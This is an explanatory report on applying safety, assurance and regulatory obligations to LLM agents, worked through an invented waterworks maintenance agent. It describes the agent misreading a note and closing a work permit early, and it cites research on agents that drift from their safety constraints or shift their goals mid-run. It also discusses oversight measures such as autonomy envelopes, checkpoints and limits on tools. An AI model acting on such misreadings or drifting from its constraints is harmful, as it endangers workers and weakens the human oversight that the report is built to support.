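# Applying safety and assurance requirements to autonomous LLM agents

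## What assurance obligations require and what an LLM agent is

An assurance obligation is a duty to make a system acceptably safe or reliable and to show with evidence that it is. The duty may come from a law, a technical standard, a supervisor or a contract. Such duties apply to railway signalling, medical devices, chemical plants and banks' credit models. Engineers and regulators have spent decades working out how to meet them, mostly for systems whose designers settle the behaviour before the system is put into use.

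An LLM agent does not fit that description well. A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that generates text a fragment at a time. An LLM agent combines such a model with the software, tools, memory and permissions that let it choose and carry out actions in sequence. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations already run agents in customer service, recruitment, clinical decision support and the management of critical infrastructure. In several of those settings, the obligations existed before the agents and still apply, so someone has to work out what each one means for a system that decides its own procedure as it runs.

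### The chain behind an obligation

Every assurance obligation links a harm to avoid, a requirement that guards against it, evidence that the system meets the requirement, and someone accountable for the result. A pump interlock at a drinking-water works is a simple example that includes all four.

At a waterworks, small feed pumps add chemicals such as chlorine while a much larger service pump moves the water. If the service pump stops while a feed pump keeps running, concentrated chemical builds up in the still water in the pipe, and when the water moves again the chemical flows to anyone with a tap open. The feed pump running into still water is the hazard, a system state that can lead to harm if the conditions around it are unfavourable. Stopping the feed pump puts the system in a safe state, one in which it can remain without causing harm.

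Wisconsin's administrative code requires waterworks to interlock each chemical feed pump with its well pump or service pump, so that the feed pump runs only when the water pump does. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for major-hazard sites, describes protective interlocks as preventing control actions that might start a hazard, whether a person or the control system attempts them.

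The wording of the requirement matters. Design guidance from the State of Connecticut does not accept wiring a feed pump to the well pump's motor starter as the only safeguard, and recommends a flow switch as well. The starter shows only that the motor has power, and water may not be moving if a shaft has sheared or a valve is closed. For cooling systems, HSE similarly advises measuring the flow of water instead of checking whether the pump has stopped.

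Evidence begins with a test before the works goes into service and has to continue afterwards, because a switch can fail without anyone noticing. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance that a hidden fault has disabled a protective device grows with time until a test finds it. For rarely used devices, a rule of thumb from HSE is to test at intervals of about a tenth of the mean time between failures, so a flow switch that fails once in ten years on average would need a test every year. Testing also has limits. It would destroy some parts, others cannot be tested while the process is running, and a badly chosen method leaves some kinds of failure hidden.

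The company that runs the plant, which British inspectors call the duty holder, is responsible for all of this. It must also prevent unauthorised modifications and verify after each authorised one that the safety function still works. In an HSE breakdown of 34 incidents involving control systems, reproduced in IEC (2022), changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20%. The specification was the primary cause of 44%, design and implementation of 15%, installation and commissioning of 6%, and operation and maintenance of 15%. The sample is small, but nearly two thirds of the failures were already in the system before it entered service, most often because the specification was wrong.

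### Where obligations come from

Functional safety standards were developed for devices like the interlock. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts, and process plants, machinery and nuclear sites have their own versions. IEC 61508 defines a safety function by what it must do and how likely it must be to do it. In IEC's example, valve Y must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in vessel X reaches 2.6 bar, and do so dependably enough to cut the risk by a factor of 150, which puts the function in the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels.

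Product-safety law places the main duty on whoever supplies the product, and the EU AI Act does the same. The provider is the party that places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. For a high-risk system, the provider must meet requirements on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The deployer, the party that uses the system under its authority, has separate duties. Much depends on the system's intended purpose, the use the provider declares for it. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act has no legal category of "agent", but that an agent satisfies every element of the Act's definition of an AI system.

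Bank supervisors treat a faulty model as a source of financial loss. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good practice as a clear statement of purpose, testing, validation (generally before first use), continued monitoring, and challenge from experts with enough independence and standing to force a change. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance, and banks must choose the controls for those themselves.

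Security control catalogues, such as SP 800-53 from the US standards institute NIST, list safeguards like access limits and logging. An organisation selects the ones its risks call for and then shows that they work. Such guidance for agents is new. According to Nannini and colleagues, the software-security group OWASP published its list of the ten main threats to agentic applications too late for the drafting cycle of the European cybersecurity standard for AI. The working draft of that standard does include a useful example of an email assistant that needs to be able to read messages but not to send or delete them.

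An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers usually call it a "safety case" when it concerns safety. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator must argue that its chosen methods achieve it. This suits new technology that doesn't yet have good detailed rules. The practice also has critics, and Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence for its effectiveness is lacking. They also concede that without the right attitude it becomes mere paperwork, as the review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 found.

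### The parts of an agent, and one task

The model inside an agent only produces text. The software around it, which developers call the scaffold, assembles the model's input, looks in its output for a request in an agreed format, and runs the tool that the request names. A tool is ordinary software, such as a database query or an ordering form. Memory holds the earlier steps of the task and sometimes notes from earlier tasks. Permissions are the access rights under which the tools run. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) describe a loop that most agents share, in which the agent observes the current state, reasons about it, acts, updates its memory, and repeats these steps until a stopping condition is met.

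In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a maintenance agent at a water treatment works has five tools, which let it read sensor records, read work orders, request pump isolations, order parts and close work permits. Isolating a pump cuts it off from power and water so that a fitter can work on it safely. Closing the permit signals to the control room that the work is over and the pump may run. The agent handles 200 tasks a day at 15 tool calls each, or 3,000 calls a day and a little over a million a year.

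The agent receives a work order to investigate and arrange repair of service pump 2, where vibration has risen for three days. The scaffold joins this order to the agent's standing instructions and a description of the five tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model chooses where to begin and outputs a request for the pump's vibration record. Ordinary code checks the format of the request, runs the query and appends the result. The model attributes the vibration to a worn bearing and requests earlier work orders on the same pump, which code fetches. Next the model requests an isolation. The permit system checks that pump 2 exists and that the reason field isn't empty, but it cannot check that pump 2 is the right pump. Control-room staff carry out the isolation, the model picks a bearing from the catalogue, and the ordering system places the order.

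When the part arrives, a fitter installs it and types "bearing in, guard to follow" into the work order. The scaffold resumes the task. The model interprets the note to mean that the job is finished and submits a request to close the permit. The permit system closes it because all the required fields are complete, so the pump can now start with its guard off.

The log of those calls, with what the agent observed after each, is the trajectory of the task. Software executed every step correctly, but the model misinterpreted five words, and code that checks fields could not catch that mistake. The dosing interlock is a protective layer, meaning a check, device or person that prevents harm when the agent acts wrongly. It would still have stopped the chemical feed if pump 2 had stopped, because it responds to flow and not to anything the agent writes, but it does not protect the fitter.

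Assurance therefore concerns the agent together with its tools and permissions. The same model with only the two reading tools could still mislead people, but it could not close a permit. EU law makes a similar distinction. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent built on another company's general-purpose model involves two regulated objects, the model and the system, and that different companies are often responsible for them. Whoever approves the invented agent must also state its operating limits, meaning the conditions, tools, permissions and length of unattended work that the approval covers.

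### Six assumptions that an agent strains

Conventional obligations depend on six assumptions about the system being assessed. The interlock satisfies them so easily that nobody at the works would think to write them down.

1. The item is fixed: the relay in the cabinet is the relay that the engineer tested. An agent is an assembly of model, instructions, tools, documents and memory, some of it under other companies' control and some of it changing as the agent works.
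2. The item has a stated purpose, and a new purpose would mean new wiring. An edit to an agent's instructions can give it a new use without anyone recording a change to the model.
3. An engineer can list the behaviour: with two yes-or-no inputs, pump running and water flowing, the interlock has four cases. The invented agent could in principle arrange 15 calls to five tools in 5¹⁵ ways, about 30 billion, before anyone counts the pump numbers and free text inside each call.
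4. Tests repeat, so that a pass today is good evidence about the same conditions tomorrow. An agent can take different steps, and reach a different result, from an identical starting point.
5. Changes come as discrete releases that somebody can review before they take effect. An agent is open to behavioural drift, a change over time in what it does with no deliberate new release.
6. An overseer can follow what happens, as an operator can with one pump and one light on a panel. The invented agent makes a call every 29 seconds around the clock, and the explanation for each comes from the same model that chose it.

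The figure of 30 billion is an upper bound, because most of those arrangements are nonsense that no agent would produce. Even so, there are too many cases for anyone to certify an agent by checking each one. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) contrasts the explicit state machines of classical safety engineering with an agent's control flow, which emerges as the agent generates text from a growing record of the task. As a result, an agent may retry endlessly, shift its goal, or gradually stop following its safety constraints during a run, rather than crash. Tests of single answers do not reveal any of these failures.

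Repeatability has the best measurements. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task in two test suites, one with 165 general-assistant tasks and the other with 26 airline customer-service tasks. Where the model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each text fragment, to zero. Rounding in parallel arithmetic and the load on the supplier's servers can still alter the output. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04.

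Average consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a varying order. That may hardly matter for a chatbot, but pump maintenance depends largely on doing the steps in the right order. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per suite and warn that other scaffolds could give quite different results. They also ran the reasoning models at their default settings, so the figures include some ordinary sampling noise. These limitations do not make a single passed test adequate evidence.

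The case about identity, purpose and change rests more on reasoning than on measurement. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) argues that bank practice presupposes a model with a "stable identity" between reviews, meaning that its weights (the numbers fixed by training), its inputs and its kind of output stay the same until somebody declares a change. But a supplier can update the weights of an agent's model on its own schedule, so a bank may be running a different model from the one it validated. The paper's proposed remedy, a continuously updated inventory of agents, has so far been tested only in a simulation with 17 agents. The diagnosis does not depend on that remedy, and it is hard to dispute wherever a supplier reserves the right to change the model.

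Older systems never met the six assumptions either. A fifth of the incidents in the HSE breakdown came from changes after commissioning, the Federal Reserve acknowledges in its guidance that banks often cannot see the code of models they buy, and people are not repeatable at all. Safety engineers have long dealt with this by giving very little credit to components they cannot vouch for. HSE typically assumes that an operator who has to act on a demand will fail one time in ten. It counts the failure of an ordinary process control system as a cause of hazards and never counts the system as a defence. In the same guidance, which dates from a time when parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts, HSE calls the use of any learning system for direct process control "novel" and asks for a specific assessment of the risks.

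A safety argument can assume little about the agent's reliability when a dependable safeguard backs it up. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that developers are producing safety mechanisms for agents faster than anyone can produce the theory needed to combine and certify them. At the invented works, an engineer can leave the agent out of the safety argument for chemical dosing because the interlock works whatever the agent does. The gap appears when the agent closes a permit, because no such device exists there and the fitter's safety depends on whether the model interpreted the note correctly.

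## Deciding which obligations apply and who carries them

When the invented agent closes a permit early, three authorities could have an interest: the workplace safety inspector, the authority that enforces the EU AI Act, and, if the log names the fitter, the data protection regulator. Each applies different rules to different companies. To sort this out, someone has to list every external action the agent can take, match each action to the rules it triggers, and assign each resulting duty to a named company.

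The list covers actions because legal obligations depend on what an agent does. Nannini and colleagues analysed eight scenarios under EU law, from a smart-home agent that reads meters to an agent that repairs an energy utility's control systems. In every one, the agent's external effects, not its internal architecture, determined which laws applied. An agent that screens CVs and one that summarises meeting notes can run on identical software, but the AI Act classes the first as high-risk and applies only transparency requirements to the second.

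### The action inventory

An inventory has one row for each tool, recording what the tool can change, which data it reads or writes, which system it connects to and whom it can affect. The entries should describe what the agent's credentials permit, which is often more than its designers intended. If the login for ordering parts also allows cancelling orders, the inventory should include cancelling.

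Nannini and colleagues put four questions to each tool:

- Does it process personal data? If so, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies.
- Does it interface with a connected product, such as a smart meter, or a related service? That brings in the Data Act.
- Does it publish or moderate content on a platform? That brings in the Digital Services Act.
- Does it operate in a regulated sector? Medical device law is one example, and NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for critical sectors, is another.

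If the invented works is in the EU, its inventory might look like this, with every entry invented:

| Tool and system | What it can change | Data | People affected | Rules to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read sensor records (plant database) | Nothing | Pump measurements | Nobody directly | NIS2; Data Act if the pump is a connected product |
| Read work orders (maintenance system) | Nothing | Fitters' names and notes | Fitters | GDPR |
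| Request pump isolations (permit system) | Takes a pump out of service once staff act | Pump number, reason | Fitters, water customers | AI Act, NIS2, workplace safety law |
| Order parts (purchasing system) | Spends money | Supplier contacts | Suppliers | Contracts, GDPR |
| Close work permits (permit system) | Lets a pump run again | Permit record | Fitters | AI Act, workplace safety law |

The entries on workplace safety law, which applies to employers in every sector, come from asking who could get hurt. The four questions would not have led to them.

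Some data flows involve no tool and are easy to miss. The scaffold sends the whole task record with every request to the model. If a supplier hosts the model, a fitter's name that enters the record at the second of 15 calls therefore goes to that supplier with each of the next 13 requests. Memory kept between tasks is another flow. Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents in February 2026. In Nannini and colleagues' summary, it calls for separate memory for each user and each processing activity, strict retention periods and a way to erase personal data.

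An inventory goes out of date as soon as somebody adds a tool. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a financial application that at first only presents information but may later gain functions that bring it within regulation.

### Nine kinds of agent and twelve steps

Nannini and colleagues sort common agents into nine categories and list the rules that each is likely to trigger. The table below shortens their list and leaves out most mentions of the GDPR, which they expect to apply to almost every agent.

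| Category | Typical actions | Rules likely to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, changes orders, pays refunds | AI Act transparency duties; high-risk if it feeds credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Screens and ranks CVs, schedules interviews | AI Act high-risk duties; GDPR rules on automated decisions |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Transparency; Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into digital products |
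| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments | High-risk if it assesses creditworthiness; investment rules if it advises |
| Sales and marketing | Drafts messages, publishes posts, runs advertising | Transparency, including marking of synthetic content; ePrivacy Directive |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Transparency; copyright |
| IT operations | Restarts, patches and scales systems | NIS2 for essential services; high-risk if it runs critical infrastructure |
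| Healthcare | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses | Medical device law; AI Act high-risk duties |
| Personal assistant | Drafts email, books travel, keeps a calendar | Transparency; GDPR for the contents of email |

The table is more useful for raising questions about an agent than for classifying it. The invented maintenance agent resembles an IT operations agent when it deals with pumps and an accounting agent when it orders parts. The healthcare row is also too broad. The original table calls these agents high-risk "by definition", but according to the paper's text, this depends on whether the agent's intended purpose meets the definition of a medical device. An agent that only books appointments probably doesn't meet it.

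For a provider, they then propose twelve steps, numbered from zero:

0. Decide whether the product is an AI system, and how many systems it contains.
1. Identify who supplies the underlying model and obtain its documentation.
2. Classify the system as high-risk or not, and write down the reasons.
3. Set up a quality management system.
4. Set up risk management that covers health, safety and fundamental rights.
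5. Govern the data, including data that the agent generates as it works.
6. Design the logging, transparency and human oversight.
7. Restrict the agent's privileges in software outside the model.
8. Check whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies.
9. Inventory the agent's external actions and map them to other legislation.
10. Carry out the conformity assessment.
11. Monitor the system after release and watch for behavioural drift.

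Step 0 is difficult because it can be unclear what counts as one system. An agent that delegates to three specialist agents could be one system or four, depending on whether anyone places the specialists on the market separately.

Nannini and colleagues call the inventory the provider's foundational task, but it comes at step 9, long after the classification that depends on it. A team following the list would do better to draw up the inventory before step 2 and return to it at step 9.

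The scheme comes from research on legal documents, including draft standards that may still change. Nobody had announced an enforcement action under the AI Act when the paper appeared, so no court or authority had tested the paper's legal interpretations.

### The invented agent under the AI Act

A system can be high-risk under the Act by two routes. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product under certain EU product laws, such as machinery or a medical device, or a safety component of one, where that product needs a third-party assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. The hypothetical agent isn't part of a pump that a manufacturer sells, so Annex III is the route to test.

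Point 2 of that annex covers AI systems that the provider intends as safety components in critical infrastructure, including water supply. As adopted in 2024, Article 3(14) of the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Recital 55 gives a narrower description. It refers to systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without, such as systems that monitor water pressure. Recitals guide interpretation but don't override a law's articles. The Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, changed parts of the Act, so anyone classifying a system should use the definition in the consolidated text.

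Suppose the agent only drafts repair plans from sensor records and work orders, and a human planner decides what to do. It performs no safety function, and a bad draft can cause harm only if the planner adopts it, so the better reading is that the agent is not a safety component.

That reading weakens if the draft lists the valves to shut before work begins. A hurried planner may copy the list into the permit, and the fitter could then be injured if the list omits a valve. The definition refers to a failure that endangers people, but does not specify whether a person must be involved between the failure and the harm. A provider can avoid most of this doubt by keeping isolation steps out of the drafts. If doubt remains, Article 6(3) lets the provider of an Annex III system document why the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. The provider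 can still expect to have to register the system, because in their March 2026 negotiating positions Parliament and Council both rejected a proposal to drop registration.

If the agent has a tool that isolates pumps directly, its failure endangers people, which meets the second half of the definition. If it isolates the wrong pump, the fitter starts work on a machine that can still run. If it isolates too many, customers lose pressure.

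A careful provider would treat this version as high-risk, because isolating a pump is itself a protective measure for the person working on it. A provider could object that the agent does maintenance and protects nothing, and that all ordinary control software would be high-risk if dangerous failure were enough to qualify. This objection is serious and Recital 55 supports it, but it fits this tool badly.

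The agent in the original example closes permits without anyone's approval, which clears pumps to run. That is hard to describe as anything but a safety function, although a lawyer could still argue that Annex III is about protecting the water supply, not the fitter. The agent can only request isolations, so a team that tested only the isolation tool would have missed the issue and might have grouped the agent with the harmless planner.

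If the agent is high-risk under point 2, its provider can assess it by internal control, without an outside body. Biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that may need a third-party assessment.

High-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, and the new dates still stood in early October. In April, when those dates were only negotiating positions, Nannini and colleagues told providers to keep August 2026 as the legal baseline, but that advice is now out of date.

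The hypothetical agent that directly controls pumps would therefore have to comply by 2 December 2027. A manufacturer that built the same agent into a pump as a safety component would have until 2 August 2028 if the pump needs a third-party assessment.

Several other duties apply sooner. The GDPR already covers the fitters' names. NIS2 requires essential services to give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours, which matters to the works as a supplier of drinking water. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, although an agent offered purely as a web service may fall outside it. The revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in late 2026, adds strict liability for damage caused by defective software.

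### Stating a purpose for an agent that can do many things

These classifications depend on the agent's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) of the Act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. A provider can state the purpose of a CV screener in one sentence. But an agent that can browse the web, store files and run code might book travel and later rank job applicants, and its provider cannot know at design time which of these a customer will want. If the provider states the purpose as "assists with office work", an assessor has nothing definite to test, and if it tries to list every use, the list would never be complete.

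Nannini and colleagues see two options for the provider of such a platform. It can restrict the platform's purpose, both in the contract and in the software, or it can build the platform to meet the strictest rules that any foreseeable use would trigger. The second option is expensive, so most providers will prefer a narrow purpose.

The law calls for a narrow declared purpose, which gives the assessor a definite claim to check. It can also relieve the provider of duties under Article 25(2). If a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally cooperate and hand over documentation, unless the provider clearly ruled out that change.

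A provider can easily write a declaration that doesn't match what its system can do. Nannini and colleagues argue that a general statement that a system is "not intended for high-risk use" won't hold up under scrutiny if the system's tools make such use trivial. Suppose a vendor tells the invented waterworks that its agent "drafts pump maintenance plans for a planner to review", but the agent's credentials also let it isolate pumps. The declaration then omits something the agent can do. The provider must also assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that the waterworks might use the agent to isolate pumps.

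The alternative is to infer the purpose from the agent's tools. An inspector can check a list of tools in an afternoon, and a company cannot disguise it with marketing. This also fits the finding that external effects trigger the rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reasons similarly about whether a company needs authorisation. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the regulator advises companies to assess what their agents actually do, because calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation.

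Inferring an agent's purposes from its tools can attribute too many purposes to it or miss one it has. An agent with a browser can reach a recruitment site, a bank and a medical portal, so it would be assigned every purpose at once, and nearly every general agent would be high-risk. An agent with only a document reader can rank job applicants in plain text, and nobody could tell that from its tool list. The statute is also an obstacle, because classification under it depends on what the provider intends, not on what the software could do.

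The tool list is best used to check the declared purpose. The provider states a narrow purpose and then justifies each tool by it. If a tool goes beyond that purpose, the provider either removes the tool or widens the purpose and classifies the system again. The hypothetical planning agent would therefore have only read-only tools. This check works well for specific tools, such as a permit system, but poorly for browsers and code execution. For those, the provider has to restrict which sites or commands the agent can use instead of shortening the tool list.

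The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on high-risk classification, and they were still unpublished when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April. It therefore remained unclear whether a general-purpose platform counts as recruitment AI when a customer uses it to screen applicants but the provider never designed it for that.

### Who carries each duty

In the simplest arrangement, one company supplies the model, a second builds the agent and a third uses it. The main duties under the AI Act then fall as follows, assuming that the agent is high-risk:

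| Duty | Carried by | What that party depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model, follow copyright law, summarise the training data | Model supplier | Its own records |
| State the intended purpose and manage risks, including the model's known limits | Agent provider | The supplier's documentation |
| Meet the accuracy, logging and oversight requirements and assess conformity | Agent provider | Agreements with suppliers of tools and components |
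| Follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor use | Deployer | The provider's instructions |
| Monitor the agent after release and report serious incidents | Agent provider | Reports and logs from the deployer |

The provider has to find and manage any weakness that matters for pump maintenance, even if the supplier's documentation omits it. Suppliers of models that pose systemic risk have extra duties, including adversarial testing and incident reporting.

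One company can be both provider and deployer, as the works in the invented example would be if it built the agent on a purchased model. A company can also take on a role unintentionally. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

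Suppose the works buys the draft-only planning agent and an engineer later connects it to the isolation system to save time. On the reading above, the agent is now high-risk and the works is its provider. The works must then carry out risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software it didn't write. If the vendor had ruled out in writing any such use, the works can't demand the vendor's files. Anyone able to connect a tool can therefore change the company's legal position, so only people who understand this should be allowed to connect tools.

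Fine-tuning can also change a company's role in relation to the model. The Commission's guidelines treat a company as a model provider if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. Few companies that adapt a large model will come near that threshold, and it does not bind the courts.

The Act puts hardly any duties on tool suppliers that provide neither a model nor an AI system, such as the vendor of the invented permit system. Article 25(4) instead requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with these suppliers on the information and access it needs for compliance. With five fixed tools, the provider can arrange these agreements as part of ordinary purchasing. If an agent finds new tools as it runs, it may call one whose operator has never heard of the provider, so no agreement can exist. Nannini and colleagues find nothing in the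 published guidance or draft standards that fills this gap. For a high-risk agent, the practical response is to fix the list of tools in advance.

Data protection law assigns duties using different roles from the AI Act. The controller decides the purpose and essential means of processing personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Spain's data protection authority holds that the controller remains responsible even when an agent acts autonomously. The works in the invented example would normally be the controller for its fitters' data whether or not it is the provider under the AI Act, so it needs a separate record of roles for each law.

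### Three regulatory choices outside the EU

Authorities outside the EU have had to decide whether agents need their own rules. US bank supervisors left agents out of an existing framework, the FCA applied its existing rules to them, and Singapore wrote a voluntary framework for them.

In the US, a footnote in SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's revised guidance on model risk, excludes agents, though a bank that uses one still has to control it. SR 26-2 replaced most of SR 11-7 in April 2026. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes a case in which the guidance covers a credit-scoring model but not the agent that helps to validate it. In the paper's design, the agent can propose findings but cannot approve a model or waive a test, and a workflow without any language model is kept as a fallback. Nobody has yet run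 this design with a real agent.

There is a good case for excluding agents from the guidance. It was written for stable models, and applying it to agents could have produced a lot of paperwork about the wrong things. Banks can also change their own controls faster than supervisors can revise a letter. But two banks may adopt very different controls for the same agent, and there is no shared minimum against which to judge either.

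The FCA chose to apply its existing rules. *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which it published on 24 November 2026, addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent whether they build it or buy it. Firms must show that they understand "the degree of autonomy those systems have", the risks, and the controls needed "in real time and in stress situations", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks in their areas. The FCA can fine firms, ban individuals from regulated work and prosecute.

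The expectations also cover customers' own agents. A firm has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The Paypers adds that firms should consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, and who would be liable if one went wrong. In separate advice, the FCA tells consumers they can either approve each of an agent's transactions or let it act within preset limits.

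Data protection remains a separate duty, regulated in Britain by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The FCA and the ICO belong to the same forum of digital regulators, which issued a joint statement on personal AI agents shortly before the FCA published its page. A bank whose agent reads customers' messages may have to answer to both regulators for the same action.

Existing rules have the advantage of applying now, which matters because firms are already deploying agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of 105 firms had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. This figure covers only the firms that replied, not the whole sector. In October the FCA also found that some firms had deployed AI tools before settling who was accountable. Staff had no clear route for escalating risks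 when they emerged, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

The drawback of "reasonable steps" is that it makes clear which manager will take the blame but not how many tests or approvals are enough. The FCA's October examples of good practice help a little, though they create no new expectations, and Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the regulator will expect more as systems gain autonomy. Another drawback is that tools that give general financial information without a personal recommendation are not regulated at all. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that this boundary may eventually have to move, but that the decision was not the FCA's alone.

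Singapore's January 2026 framework is voluntary. It was written for agents, so its users don't have to adapt rules meant for credit models or investment advisers. A government can also revise a voluntary text quickly, which suits a technology whose failures are still being discovered. One objection is that the companies that most need a framework are the least likely to adopt a voluntary one.

A contract can partly answer that objection. If the invented works made compliance with a voluntary framework a condition of purchase, its vendor would have an assurance obligation to give the works evidence of compliance. The works would have to name the framework version and the evidence it wants, because a promise to "follow" recommendations is hard to enforce.

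## Setting operating limits and finding hazards

Besides knowing that an agent arranges pump maintenance, an assessor needs to know when it may run, which pumps it may touch and how long it may work before somebody checks on it. For simple equipment, the manufacturer can print such limits on a plate, like the rated load of a lift. Systems that make decisions without direct human control need a longer description. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains how to write one. The guidance, from the University of York, takes its examples from cars, ships, robots and insulin pumps.

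The developer first defines which functions the system performs autonomously. For example, an office delivery robot might carry packages by itself but rely on a person to load them. Next, the developer writes an operational domain model, which describes the conditions in which they can show that the system is acceptably safe. They then list the scenarios that can arise in those conditions, such as a robot and an office worker approaching the same blind corner.

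Choosing how much detail to include in the model is difficult. A model of an office that lists only "walls" doesn't distinguish the translucent ones, which a laser sensor can't detect, but listing every property of every wall produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to revise the model repeatedly, and suggest checking the scenarios against records from real operation.

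A system also has to detect when it is leaving its domain. A car allowed to drive itself only on motorways must recognise when a diversion has put it on a minor road. Hawkins and colleagues accept a conservative proxy when no sensor measures a condition directly. A car with a rainfall limit could treat the limit as reached when its automatic wipers switch to their rapid setting, provided they switch in lighter rain than the limit.

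Proxies matter even more for LLM agents, because people tend to write an agent's limits in ordinary language. "Routine maintenance only" is a sensible limit for the invented agent at the water treatment works, but only the model could judge whether a job is routine, and the model is the part under assessment. The works could instead accept only work orders with one of twelve job codes (an invented number) that the maintenance manager has approved. Ordinary software can check the job code. Some routine jobs will have no approved code and go to a person, which takes a little time.

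### Autonomy, actions and length of work

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* adapts this idea to LLM agents. It separates the question of whether an agent may act at all under current conditions from the question of how much it may do once allowed to act.

The operational design domain, which is much the same as York's domain model, determines whether the agent may act. It covers the physical set-up, what the sensors can observe, and context such as the time of day. The paper adds authorisation rules and social constraints such as privacy. At the invented works, the domain might require that a service pump is running, that flow readings are less than ten minutes old, that no emergency is under way, that a supervisor is on duty, and that the work order contains no medical details about staff. The check returns yes or no. If it returns no, the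 software restricts the plan or a person takes over.

How much the agent may do is its autonomy envelope, which the paper writes as

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

Here ŵ is the current estimate of the state of the world, L is the autonomy level, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is the longest stretch of work before a checkpoint. Because the envelope depends on ŵ, it can shrink when conditions get worse. Hawkins and colleagues use a similar concept, the reduced operating domain. For example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors can still take people to a safe place, but only at low speed.

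The paper doesn't give a scale for L. A single level would suit the works badly, because an agent can safely read sensor records alone but cannot safely close permits alone. It makes more sense to set the level for each tool. With invented values, the envelope might look like this:

| | Normal conditions | Only one service pump available, or flow readings over a minute old |
|---|---|---|
| L, autonomy level | Reads records and orders parts up to €500 alone; requests isolations, which control-room staff carry out | Reads records and orders parts up to €500 alone; drafts isolation requests for a planner |
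| Π, permitted actions | Both reading tools, parts orders, isolation requests for the pump named in the work order | Both reading tools, parts orders |
| H, work before a checkpoint | 20 tool calls or one isolation request, whichever comes first | 10 tool calls |

Neither column includes closing permits. The works has removed that tool from the agent, and the fitter now closes the permit.

An ordinary task takes 15 calls, so a limit of 20 rarely interrupts one but stops an agent that keeps retrying. A limit in hours would work poorly because a task may wait days for a part. A much lower call limit, such as a checkpoint every 5 calls, would give staff 600 checks a day, or one every 2.4 minutes. Doshi, Hong and colleagues warn in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) that people grow used to frequent confirmation requests and tire of them.

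The position paper also derives probability bounds for an architecture that includes these checks, but a team can use the triple without the bounds. A more serious limitation is that everything depends on the estimate ŵ. If ŵ is out of date, the software will apply the wrong column of the table.

### Permissions outside the model

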